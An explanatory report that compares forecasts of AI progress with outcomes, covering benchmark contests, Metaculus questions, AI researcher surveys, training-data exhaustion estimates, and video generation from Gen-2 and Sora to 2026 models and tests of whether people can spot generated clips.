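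Toews predicted that some members of the public would start using driverless cars for everyday travel. He cited "many dozens of residents" in San Francisco and Phoenix as evidence that this had come true. Lambert expected to take his first driverless ride in 2023 and thought the service would reach many other cities, such as Boston and New York, in 2024.

Lambert was also hopeful about reinforcement learning for robots. Engineers had recently used it to train four-legged robots in simulation, and he expected it to take over another application in 2023. He did not say which one, so almost any success would have fitted his prediction.

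### The forecasters' scorecards

Toews judged eight of his ten forecasts correct. MIT Technology Review judged two of its four correct, one half right and one too early to call. Benaich and Hogarth scored five out of nine, according to Air Street Press, which publishes their report. That was slightly better than the report's long-run record of 33 correct forecasts out of 69 graded, or 48%.

These scores do not show that Toews was the best forecaster. Several of his predictions required only that a trend continue or that someone start a project, whereas Benaich and Hogarth often named a company and a number. Benaich and Hogarth also graded some predictions leniently. One of their five hits was a forecast that a leading language model would train on ten times as much data as Chinchilla. The evidence was a report that GPT-4 had used about 13 trillion tokens, which is 9.3 times Chinchilla's 1.4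 trillion.

Forecasts also score better when their deadlines are short. *My AI Predictions 2023 − 2026* (2023), by someone who worked on robots at a start-up, contains forecasts written on 6 October 2023. Fifteen months later, the author judged 13 true or mostly true, six false or mostly false and three debatable. The author admitted that most of the forecasts for the last three months of 2023, such as slight improvements in AI video, had been trivial to get right.

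That list also includes predictions for 2026. Its author expected realistic video to last up to about a minute before it began to look strange, and household and factory robots to start being useful for some tasks, though they would be expensive, rare and not very reliable. The author gave each guess a 40% to 70% chance of being right.

### Why long videos were expected to be hard

Liang's reason for starting with short videos was that models handle long-range dependencies, or links between distant parts of a sequence, poorly. For example, if a woman in a red coat leaves the picture after two seconds and returns after forty, the model has to remember the coat.

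One difficulty is the amount of computation that video requires. If a model divides each 256-by-256-pixel frame into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each square into a token, it produces 256 tokens per frame. At 24 frames a second, five seconds of video contain about 31,000 tokens and a minute contains about 369,000. The computation needed to relate the tokens to one another grows with the square of their number, so the minute needs 144 times as much as the five seconds. Engineers can reduce the computation by compressing the video or by having the model process only a few seconds at a time, but the second method may lose details from earlier in the video, such as a character's red coat.

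The other difficulty is a shortage of examples. Zeta Alpha contrasted fast-changing detail, such as individual words or images, with structure on the scale of a novel's plot, and argued that there was not enough existing data to solve the problem by brute force. A two-hour film, for instance, has about 173,000 frames but only one plot, so a collection of films gives a model far more examples of how one frame follows another than of how a story holds together.

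Zeta Alpha concluded that large models would need better training methods. In the same article, it was enthusiastic about what scale had done for language models but doubted that scaling would be enough for long video.

### When text and images would run out

In October 2022, Villalobos and colleagues used two methods to predict when text and images for training would run out. One method assumed that training sets would keep growing at their historical rate, and the other derived their size from the expected growth in computing power. The table gives the median dates and 90% intervals in decimal years, so 2024.5 means the middle of 2024.

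| Type of data | Historical growth | Growth based on computing power |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024.5 (2023.6–2025.8) | 2024.1 (2023.2–2025.3) |
| Lower-quality text | 2032.4 (2028.4–2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6–2048.9) |
| Images | 2046.0 (2037.0–2062.8) | 2038.8 (2032.0–2049.8) |

The team wrote that if the assumptions were right, data would become the main bottleneck and AI progress might slow down. They also warned that they could not predict how efficiently future models would use data.

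The estimate for images overstates the supply available to developers of image generators. Villalobos and colleagues counted each second of usable YouTube video as one image, which gave 120 to 620 billion images for 2022. They added 170 billion to a trillion pictures from Instagram, Snapchat, WhatsApp and Facebook. Many of those pictures were in private messages that developers could not collect, and few would have had descriptive captions like those Stable Diffusion learned from.

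Toews predicted at the end of 2022 that developers would start to run out of text for language models, and a year later he graded this as correct because they were "much closer" to doing so. The grade was generous, since any growth in training sets would have brought them closer. In their 2024 revision, Villalobos and colleagues gave a new median of 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032, for when developers would use up all public human-written text.

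The main reason for the change was that they no longer treated books, scientific papers and similar sources as a separate, scarce stock. Other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than hand-picked collections. There was also evidence that a model could learn from the same text several times before the benefit faded. The revised calculation works like this:

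1. The part of the web that search engines index holds about 510 trillion tokens of text, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion.
2. After removing duplicates, developers can use between 10% and 40% of the text without much loss of performance.
3. Repeating the remaining text can make it worth up to about five times as much. The two adjustments roughly cancel out, which leaves an effective stock of around 400 trillion tokens.
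4. The largest training sets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens, and their size was growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would pass 330 trillion in four years and 400 trillion soon afterwards, in 2028.

The team also estimated that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion, without giving a range for either. Together that is more than three times the indexed text.

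In the discussion below *My AI Predictions 2023 − 2026*, the author and a commenter disagreed about whether training on pictures and video would help language models. The commenter argued that most computing power would go to multimodal training once text ran out, and that progress might then slow for years because models learn less from pictures and video than from text. The author replied that there must be room for large improvements, since models learn much less efficiently than people, and that models could also generate text or practise in virtual environments. The commenter agreed that this was possible but saw no reason to expect such methods to be ready just when developers needed them.

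Villalobos and colleagues leaned towards the author's view. They expected synthetic data and transfer from other modalities to get developers past the bottleneck, but had no numerical estimate of how much either would contribute. They also cited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who in 2023 estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would halt scaling.

### Why robots needed so many trials

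In The Batch's *Hopes for 2023 from Yoshua Bengio, Been Kim, Douwe Kiela, Reza Zadeh* (2022), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio pointed out that a model needs far more play than a person does to learn a new video game. He did not believe larger models and more data would close this gap. He thought models also had to discover high-level concepts and reason about how they relate, as people do.

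The gap is more serious for robots than for game-playing programs because a real robot cannot practise faster than real time. If a task took 30 seconds and a robot needed a million attempts, one machine would have to work nonstop for almost a year. Someone would also have to put the objects back after each attempt and repair whatever broke. Engineers can run thousands of simulated copies at once, which is presumably why Zeta Alpha wanted the problem solved in simulation first.

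Lambert's example of four-legged robots suggests that the obstacle was more serious for some skills than others. Those robots learned mostly in simulation and then adapted quickly to the real world. Handling objects is harder to simulate because success can depend on small details of friction, shape and grip.

Zeta Alpha's forecast also did not allow for the possibility that a robot would need less trial and error if it could copy human demonstrations and draw on knowledge from the web. RT-2 used this approach in 2023. But demonstrations were scarce too, and in January 2024 MIT Technology Review still described the lack of data as the main problem for general-purpose robots. By then, Google DeepMind had pooled robot data with 33 university laboratories, and Lerrel Pinto at New York University had recruited volunteers to film around their homes with an iPhone attached to a litter picker.

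### Weak benchmarks

Zeta Alpha described the lack of strong, standardised benchmarks as a key obstacle to causal representation learning, an approach to image understanding that aims to teach models what causes what in a scene, not just which things tend to appear together. It expected vision researchers to move in 2023 from testing models on familiar kinds of pictures to testing their robustness and their performance on unfamiliar kinds.

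A weak benchmark slows a field down because researchers can't tell which of two methods is better. Been Kim, a researcher at Google Brain, illustrated this with a University of Tübingen team's finding that neural networks recognise objects more by texture than by shape. A network may therefore identify an elephant by its skin. In ordinary photographs the skin and outline belong to the same animal, so a network that ignores shape can still score well. A picture of a cat with an elephant's skin would show whether the network relies on texture or shape.

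Douwe Kiela, an adjunct professor at Stanford, saw an "evaluation crisis" across AI and called for tests that resemble real use. By October 2023, the State of AI Report had noted that people were increasingly judging language models by "vibes" because formal benchmarks had become less conclusive, TIME reported.

### Computing power

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, named computing power and data as bottlenecks for start-ups, many of which depended on models that others had released. She thought the US government might respond by paying for shared computing resources. Zeta Alpha saw the same divide between large companies and universities, and added that the most prominent projects now also needed dozens of first-rate engineers. It expected academic researchers to focus on examining and extending existing models.

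These forecasters thought the shortage of computing power limited who could take part more than it limited what was possible. Li's colleague Chris Manning expected better algorithms to ease the shortage, particularly sparse models, which need less computation and memory.

Robots need quick commands, which had kept Gato and RT-1 small, and a larger budget could not simply remove that need. The conflict between size and speed was clear within the year in RT-2. *State of AI Report 2023* (Benaich, 2023) noted that RT-2's large model connected language and vision to robot actions but issued commands slowly.

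## Numerical forecasts of text, vision and physical tasks

Most forecasts for 2023 were too vague to show whether people misjudged text more than other fields. Three larger projects allow a better comparison because their forecasters made numerical predictions about text and other tasks in the same form. They are a contest that began in 2021, a tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus, and a series of surveys of AI researchers.

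### Steinhardt's contest on four benchmarks

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, consist of text. The third, Something Something v2, consists of short videos of people handling objects, and the model has to name the action, such as pushing something from left to right. The fourth uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories such as cats and aeroplanes. An attacker changes the pixels slightly to fool the model, and the score is the percentage of pictures the model still classifies correctly.

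Between 60 and 70 people took part on the platform Hypermind. For each score they gave a probability distribution, which shows how sure they were as well as what they expected. Contests like this usually pay according to a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best on average by reporting what they really believe. The Brier score is one example. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q but reports p, the expected penalty is:

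q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The expected penalty is smallest when forecasters report the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.25 for exaggerating to 90%. Scoring rules for whole distributions work similarly, rewarding forecasters who put a lot of probability close to the true score.

The financial incentive was small. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 for all four years, or about $20 per forecaster per year. Because the pool was fixed, anyone who explained a good argument in public helped rivals take a larger share.

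| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference in points | Errors compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | 43% fewer |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | 24% fewer |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | 9% fewer |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | 13% more |

The forecasters' 90% intervals contained both vision results but neither text result. The last column of the table adjusts for saturation, which is when scores flatten as they approach the maximum. A benchmark at 73% can rise by only 27 more points, so a small forecasting error there may matter more than the same error on MATH. The four benchmarks rank in the same order with or without this adjustment.

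The large forecasting error on MATH was partly due to luck. Google published Minerva's score of 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the date the forecasts were for. If the paper had appeared a day later, the record would have been below 10% and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic. MMLU is better evidence of a general surprise, because the record there was almost identical to the score Chinchilla had achieved months earlier.

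MATH was also a new benchmark that few teams had tried, and scores on new benchmarks can jump quickly once researchers start working on them. On LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the first paper. CIFAR-10, by contrast, dates from 2009. Some of the difference between text and vision may therefore come from the age of the benchmarks.

The CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence about ordinary image recognition, because a model can get better at recognising normal pictures without becoming harder to fool. The contest's evidence about ordinary vision therefore comes from one video benchmark, where progress was slightly faster than expected.

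Hypermind's software also limited the width of the distributions forecasters could enter, so some looked more confident than they were. One participant, Eli Lifland, thought there was a 40% chance that his interval for MMLU would have included the result without this limit. He was about 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had separately paid the group Samotsvety about $2,500 for a forecast of MATH in 2026, with no limit on its width. The score reached in June 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

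*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) gives the contest's second-year results, but only for text. The best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, the latter from GPT-4. In 2021 forecasters had expected 21% on MATH by 2023 and 52% by 2025. They could revise their forecasts in summer 2022, and this time the MATH result fell within the forecast range, but the MMLU result was again far above its range.

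Other forecasters had learned more from the first year. The results fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's own July 2022 forecast for MATH and the 66th percentile of his forecast for MMLU. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. In a separate tournament that Ezra Karger and colleagues ran that year, superforecasters (people with a strong general forecasting record) had not foreseen Minerva and at first put their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at only 55%. AI experts in the tournament ended with a median of 80%.

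The 2023 score for MATH also depended on the contest's rules. The work that produced the 69.6% score also included a method that added about ten points, but it used training data that the rules did not allow. Within weeks, GPT-4 with a tool for running code reached 84.3%, and readers of Steinhardt's article argued about whether such a result should count. One objected that a program can solve some competition problems by trying a thousand possible answers, so the score no longer measures problem-solving.

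More recent forecasts have focused on other questions. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the 2025 survey by the website AI Digest helps track a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then improves rapidly.

### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

The tournament covered vision more thoroughly. The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

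Prieto looked at where each result fell in the crowd's distribution. A result was at the 90th percentile if the crowd had given a 90% chance of a lower one. Unbiased forecasts should produce results scattered evenly between the 0th and 100th percentiles. Across all 69 questions they did, but two opposite errors were offsetting each other. Benchmark scores improved faster than the crowd expected, while computing power and the number of research papers grew more slowly than it expected.

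The crowd was not very accurate. About 70% of its forecasts beat a flat distribution that treats every possible answer as equally likely. Its average logarithmic score, on which a flat distribution gets zero, was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus.

Prieto did not compare text with images, but the results for individual questions allow that comparison. Of the 69 questions, 32 concerned benchmarks: 19 on images, 11 on text and two on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. None concerned speech, music or robots. In the table, a higher percentile always means faster progress than the crowd expected.

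| | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 19 | 11 |
| Different benchmarks or indices | 7 | 5 |
| Results better than the median forecast | 15 | 5 |
| Results in the top quarter of the forecast distribution | 10 | 5 |
| Median percentile of the result | 83rd | 51st |
| Median error, relative to the result | 1% | 1% |

Here images surprised the forecasters more than text did, the opposite of what happened in Steinhardt's contest. The main reason is probably the choice of text benchmarks. The record on SQuAD 2.0, which tests answering questions about a passage, was 90.94% in June 2021, January 2022 and February 2023. The record on WikiSQL, which tests turning questions into database queries, stayed at 87.8% from June 2021 to February 2023. ChatGPT appeared during that period, so language models were clearly improving in ways these benchmarks did not measure. For two other text benchmarks,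 the final questions counted only models trained without extra data, which excluded the large language models behind the boom.

The image results also look more surprising than they were, because a high percentile can reflect overconfidence as much as fast progress. In early 2021, the crowd forecast the June record on COCO, a test of finding objects in photographs. The middle half of its distribution ran only from 57.3 to 57.6 points, so the actual record of 58.7 was at the 97th percentile despite being just 1.3 points above the median forecast. The crowd had expected almost no change, and a paper with a better result came out about a month after the question closed.

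The pattern is weaker in forecasts made further ahead. For February 2023, about 22 months after the questions closed, four of six image results and two of four text results beat the median forecast. On PASCAL-Context, where a model labels every part of a picture, the crowd expected 63.6% and the record was 68.9%. But on miniImageNet, which tests recognition from a single example, the record was 86.1%, below the 89.9% the crowd expected.

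There is even less evidence than the totals of 19 and 11 suggest, because most benchmarks appeared in two or three questions with different deadlines, and one good paper could decide several of them. Prieto also noted that few of the deadlines were long after the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

### Surveys before and after ChatGPT

The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about physical tasks and music as well as text. It ran surveys in 2016, in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023, so the last two fall on either side of ChatGPT's release. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the answers of 2,778 researchers to the 2023 survey, 15% of those who received an invitation. The group obtained dates as follows:

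1. Each researcher considers four tasks from a list of 39, so each task receives around 250 estimates.
2. Half the researchers name the number of years until the task has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The others give the probability that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.
3. The group fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each researcher's three answers.
4. It averages the curves. The year in which the average curve reaches 50% becomes the survey's date for the task.

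A task counts as feasible if one of the richest laboratories could build a system to do it within a year, even if none chooses to. A forecast can therefore come true without anyone releasing a product or even demonstrating the system, which makes some forecasts hard to grade.

Both surveys included 32 tasks with identical wording. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, and the average date moved one year earlier. In 2023 the researchers expected a system that could produce a convincing new Taylor Swift song within five years, and one that could fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee within ten. AI Impacts' *2023 AI survey of 2778 six things* puts the date for a bestselling novel or story at about 2030, and the expected wait was less than half as long as in 2022. Wiring a new house, a task new to the 2023 survey, had the most distant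 date of the physical tasks, 17 years away.

Grace and colleagues also measured how much answers changed among the researchers who named a number of years. The second column of the table below shows how much the average wait for a 50% chance fell between the surveys, excluding the most extreme answers. The surveys were 14 months apart, so a group that still had the same calendar year in mind would have given an answer about 1.2 years shorter. The last column subtracts those 1.2 years from the fall.

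| Task | Fall in expected wait, in years | Confidence interval | Shift in calendar date |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Text** | | | |
| Write a bestselling novel or story | 6.1 | 2.4 to 9.7 | 4.9 years earlier |
| Answer factual questions with no settled answer | 5.0 | 1.1 to 8.9 | 3.8 years earlier |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2.7 | −2.3 to 7.6 | 1.5 years earlier |
| Write simple, readable Python programs | 2.5 | −0.7 to 5.7 | 1.3 years earlier |
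| Write a good high-school history essay | 1.2 | −0.2 to 2.7 | None |
| **Sound** | | | |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 2.7 | 1.1 to 4.4 | 1.5 years earlier |
| Compose and record a US Top 40 song | 2.6 | −1.2 to 6.5 | 1.4 years earlier |
| Imitate a particular artist's songs | 2.4 | −0.5 to 5.2 | 1.2 years earlier |
| Read a text aloud like a voice actor | 1.9 | −0.2 to 4.0 | 0.7 years earlier |
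| **Images and video** | | | |
| Build a 3D scene from a video and film it from a new angle | 1.9 | 0.2 to 3.7 | 0.7 years earlier |
| Recognise an object after seeing one picture | 1.2 | −2.3 to 4.7 | None |
| Sort pictures of unfamiliar objects into classes | 0.2 | −1.8 to 2.3 | 1.0 year later |
| **Physical tasks** | | | |
| Beat the fastest people in a 5 km race | 3.5 | 0.3 to 6.8 | 2.3 years earlier |
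| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 0.7 | −3.4 to 4.7 | 0.5 years later |
| Assemble any Lego set from instructions | −0.4 | −2.6 to 1.7 | 1.6 years later |

The median shift in forecast dates was 1.3 years earlier for eight text tasks and 1.4 years earlier for five sound tasks. It was zero for three image or video tasks and half a year later for three physical tasks. These figures include four similar tasks that the table leaves out. The pattern fits the idea that the language model boom made researchers more optimistic about other things computers can generate, such as songs and speech, but not about robots.

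The evidence for this is thin, though. Only the bestseller has a confidence interval that lies entirely on one side of 1.2 years, so each of the other dates in the table may be unchanged. The groups also differed in how far their forecasts could fall, because a wait can't drop below zero. Researchers who already thought in 2022 that a history essay was nearly feasible could not bring it forward by five years, but they could do so with a bestselling novel, which had seemed much further away.

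The researchers' answers about occupations show a similar contrast, except for surgeons. The expected wait until AI could fully replace AI researchers fell by about 22 years, with an interval of 9 to 35, while the wait for truck drivers did not fall. For surgeons, whose work also requires skilled hands, it fell by about six years.

The wording of the question changed the forecasts more than they shifted between the two surveys. Researchers who named a number of years gave machines an even chance of beating people at every task within 17 years, on average, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. The widely reported shift between the surveys was 13 years, with the combined date moving from 2060 to 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. Grace and colleagues could not fully explain this difference, but they suggested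 that people might think of physical work when asked about occupations and overlook it when asked about tasks.

These effects should distort the changes between surveys less than they distort the dates, because the wording of the 32 tasks stayed the same. The group invited researchers from six conferences and journals in 2023, up from two in 2022, but where it checked, people from the original two gave much the same answers as everyone else.

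### Which tasks AI has since managed

The 2016 survey has had the longest time to be tested. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the survey's median forecast dates with the years when AI first managed each task, as of 2023. The table gives a selection.

| Task | Date expected in 2016 | Year managed, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | Mid-2021 | Not yet |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2022 |
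| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2022 |
| Win a 5 km race | 2026 | Not yet |
| Assemble any Lego set | 2026 | Not yet |
| Compose a US Top 40 song | 2026 | Not yet |
| Compose a convincing Taylor Swift song | 2026 | Not yet |
| Write a bestselling novel | 2046 | Not yet |

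In 2016, researchers expected robots to fold laundry about five years before a program could write simple Python or answer open-ended questions, but programs did both first. This is the clearest sign in any of the three projects that forecasters expected text tasks too late and physical tasks too early. However, it rests on a single physical task, because the race and the Lego set were not expected until 2026. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, a 2023 review of the same answers, cautioned that other fields might unexpectedly speed up over the following five years.

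Optimism about text and other fields was also growing before ChatGPT. In a 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), machine learning researchers gave an even chance of an AI-written bestseller by 2034. They were also more optimistic than the 2016 group about AI assembling Lego sets and writing hit songs. The 2016 group's date for the bestseller is 2059 in that paper but 2046 in Asterisk. This 13-year difference probably arises because there are several ways to combine the individual answers.

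The hit song forecast is hard to grade because the task requires a song to reach the US Top 40. The AI song that reached number 27 in Germany, for example, would not count.

In video games, which combine vision with planning, how well models do depends on whether speed matters. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews a forecaster's predictions for the year, including one that no general-purpose model would play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old. By August the forecaster considered this prediction falsified. Claude Opus 4.7 had finished *Pokémon Red* in May, after about 112,000 steps over several months, and Anthropic's later model Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June in about 50 hours. The AI Impacts surveys used a different test, matching a human beginner at a randomly chosen game after less than ten minutes of play.

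## Images and video from 2023 to 2026

After 2022, generating pictures and understanding them turned out to be separate problems. Developers of video generators had to keep a scene consistent over hundreds of frames without using an impractical amount of computing power. Models that answered questions about pictures missed details any person could see.

### Fitting video into a transformer

Runway's Gen-2, from early 2023, needed several minutes to make a choppy, pixelated clip a few seconds long, according to Runway's *The Turing Reel*. Clips stayed short partly because of the computation required for attention, the step in which a transformer relates every token to every other. A minute of video at only 256 by 256 pixels contains about 369,000 tokens, so each layer would have to compare 136 billion pairs.

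In February 2024 OpenAI showed Sora, which could make a clip of up to a minute in high definition. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) describes the method:

1. A compression network shrinks the video in both space and time, so that a smaller grid of numbers stands for several neighbouring frames.
2. The system cuts this grid into spacetime patches. Each patch covers a small area of the picture for a short time and serves as one token.
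3. During training, engineers add noise to the patches, and a transformer learns to predict the clean ones from the noisy ones and a caption. This combination is called a diffusion transformer.
4. To make a new video, the system fills a grid of the desired size with random patches. The transformer removes the noise in repeated steps, working on the whole grid each time.
5. A decoder turns the finished grid back into pixels.

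A still image is a video with one frame, so Sora could learn from images too. It could also learn from videos of any shape or length, because these only change the size of the grid of patches.

OpenAI did not publish the sizes involved, but an example shows how much compression can save. Suppose that each patch covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels over four frames. For video at 24 frames a second, the numbers are then:

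| Clip | Tokens | Pairs to compare in each layer |
|---|---|---|
| One minute, 256 by 256 pixels, no compression in time | 369,000 | 136 billion |
| One minute, 256 by 256 pixels | 92,000 | 8.5 billion |
| Five seconds, 1,920 by 1,080 pixels | 243,000 | 59 billion |
| 30 seconds, 1,920 by 1,080 pixels | 1.5 million | 2.1 trillion |
| One minute, 1,920 by 1,080 pixels | 2.9 million | 8.5 trillion |

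Merging four frames into one cuts the number of comparisons to a sixteenth. Moving to high definition then multiplies that number by about 1,000, so compression makes short high-definition clips practical, but long ones still take a lot of computation.

The rest of the improvement had to come from more computing power. OpenAI published samples of the same scenes at different stages of training, and the samples improved greatly as training computation increased. This was the first prominent sign that diffusion models for video improved with scale, a relationship the 2020 scaling study had not tested. But OpenAI chose the samples itself and gave no loss curve or score.

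Diffusion also avoids generating tokens one after another. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* explains why this was a disadvantage for still images. If a standard transformer generates an n-by-n grid of tokens in reading order, the total computation grows as n⁶, so doubling the width and height multiplies it by 64. Reading order also suits images poorly, because a token depends on its neighbours below as much as on those above.

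Researchers at Peking University and ByteDance kept the language-model design but changed the order in which the model predicts tokens. Their model first predicts a single token for the whole picture, then successively finer grids up to full resolution, producing all the tokens of each grid at once. The computation required grows as n⁴, where n is the number of tokens along one side of the finest grid. On 256-by-256 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, this lowered FID (lower is better) from 18.65 to 1.73. It was the first time a GPT-style model had beaten diffusion transformers on this test. Real photographs held out of training scored 1.78, so FID could no longer measure further progress there.

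Products soon used sequential prediction too. In March 2025, OpenAI added an image generator of this general kind to GPT-4o. It could usually produce signs with legible text, which DALL-E 2 could not.

### From silent clips to 30 seconds with sound

Sora made progress on linking distant parts of a video, the difficulty Liang had named in 2022. OpenAI reported that people and objects often, though not always, stayed the same after leaving the frame and returning. Sora was worse at physics. Glass did not shatter properly, and food did not always change when someone ate it. Long clips could also become incoherent.

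The one-minute clips were a demonstration. When OpenAI released Sora to the public in December 2024, it limited clips to 20 seconds.

Sora also produced silent video, as did most of its competitors. *Vorch-Human* (2026) credits systems such as HunyuanVideo, Wan and Seedance with improving motion and how closely video followed prompts, through larger diffusion transformers, better-chosen data and further training. These models still generated only video without sound. A separate model had to add any speech or sound effects, and developers needed another step to match the sound to the frames. In May 2025, Google's Veo 3 gave a wide public the ability to generate video and sound together, in eight-second clips. Sora 2 followed in September.

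| System | Date | Longest clip | Resolution | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen-2 | Early 2023 | A few seconds | Low | No |
| Sora, as demonstrated | February 2024 | 1 minute | 1,920 by 1,080 | No |
| Sora 2 Pro | Late 2025 | 25 seconds | 1,920 by 1,080 | Yes |
| Seedance 2.5 | July 2026 | 30 seconds | 4K since November | Yes |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | November 2026 | 15 seconds | Not stated at launch | Yes |
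| MAGI-2 | November 2026 | 30 seconds | 1080p | Yes |

The figures for Sora 2 Pro come from *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. In *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, Nangia (2026) announced 15-second clips and a 30% price cut for Google's model. Oberoi (2026), in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, described the new clips as 50% longer, which implies a previous limit of 10 seconds.

The longest clip in the table is still the one OpenAI showed in February 2024. Since then, developers have added sound, sharper pictures and editing tools, and have turned a demonstration into a product people can buy. Faisal reports in *Sand.ai's MAGI-2 Makes 30 Seconds of 1080p Video With Sound* (2026) that a full 30-second clip from MAGI-2, a model made by the Beijing company Sand.ai, costs $2.40. The model has 480 billion parameters but uses only about 28 billion for each token, which keeps the cost down. 爱范儿's *即梦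 Seedance 2.5 大升级，AI 视频生成终于有了自己的 4K 生产线* (2026), a favourable review on a Chinese technology site, describes direct 4K output as a way for advertisers to avoid enlarging the picture separately.

Users can make longer videos by having the model continue from an existing clip. ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) claims that repeatedly extending a clip with Seedance 2.5 gives several minutes of video with consistent characters and settings. Users can also supply up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 sound recordings as references, which partly avoids the problem of long-range dependencies. A film-maker who wants a red coat to look the same in every shot can give the model a picture of the coat each time, so the model doesn't have to keep it in memory.

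ByteDance published no measurements of consistency. DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, a November 2026 comparison of Seedance 2.5 and three competitors, lists creators' complaints about current models: a character's face changes between shots, noodles twist unnaturally when lifted with chopsticks, and Chinese characters on signs are gibberish. The reviewers spent about 100 yuan generating a few test videos. The price of a usable video therefore depends on the number of failed attempts as well as the price per second.

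Google's Genie 4 is a world model, which generates a scene that the user can steer while it runs. gen-ai.news' *Google’s Genie 4 world model adds audio* (2026) reports that a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, compared with one minute for Genie 3. That is longer than any clip in the table, but an interactive scene and a finished clip are hard to compare by length alone.

### Why OpenAI gave up Sora

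In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the Sora app and stop offering the model to outside developers. Sora had problems with both demand and computing power. The app had reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but downloads had fallen by 45% by January, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* puts Sora's losses at roughly $1 million a day and reports that OpenAI moved its processors to a new model for coding and business use.

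Companies had to divide a limited supply of chips between video and language models, and OpenAI prioritized text and code. The Sora team stayed on to research simulations of the physical world for robotics.

Investors kept funding AI video at other companies. DoNews reported that Kling, the video business of the Chinese company Kuaishou, had raised 19.8 billion yuan from outside investors at a valuation of about $18 billion, more than Kuaishou's own market value. Sora's closure is therefore better evidence about OpenAI's priorities than about the technology.

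### Whether people can tell real video from generated video

Three groups have tested whether people can recognise video from recent models. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative test, reported in *DF26*. They showed silent five-second clips of a single person speaking to an estimated 118 volunteers, most of them students at technical universities. The volunteers correctly identified 76.0% of the real clips and 52.6% of the generated clips.

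The team describes 52.6% as barely above chance, but 50% is a misleading standard here. The volunteers called 24% of the real clips fake, so they would presumably also call a flawless imitation fake about 24% of the time. A rate of 52.6% means they noticed something wrong in many of the generated clips. The results for each model vary widely:

| Model | Starting point | Clips called fake |
|---|---|---|
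| Grok Imagine 1.0 | Text | 76.5% |
| Wan 2.6 | Text | 75.2% |
| Kling 3.0 | Text | 58.5% |
| Wan 2.2 | Text | 52.1% |
| Veo 3.1 | Text | 47.5% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | First frame of a real video | 46.0% |
| LTX 2.3 | Text | 45.4% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Text | 42.7% |
| Wan 2.2 | First frame of a real video | 33.6% |
| LTX 2.3 | First frame of a real video | 25.2% |
| Real clips | – | 24.0% |

Only LTX 2.3 starting from a real frame was indistinguishable from real footage by this measure. Each model's figure is based on about 100 to 130 answers, so small differences between models mean little.

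Grok Imagine's clips were the easiest to identify as AI-generated, although the model had the highest score of the seven on Artificial Analysis, a site that ranks models by which of two clips viewers prefer. HunyuanVideo had the lowest score, but people mistook its clips for real ones more often than Grok Imagine's. Viewers may prefer a polished, dramatic clip to one that looks like an ordinary recording, so a high ranking is not evidence of realism.

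Software did no better at first. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detection programs trained on older videos with altered faces. The best program rated a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real clip 69.7% of the time, and several were close to the 50% expected from guessing. After the team retrained the best program on clips from a single model, it scored at least 93% on this measure for three commercial models it had not been trained on. The clips evidently contained traces that most people missed. But the choice of training clips mattered, and retraining on clips from LTX 2.3 made the program worse on average.

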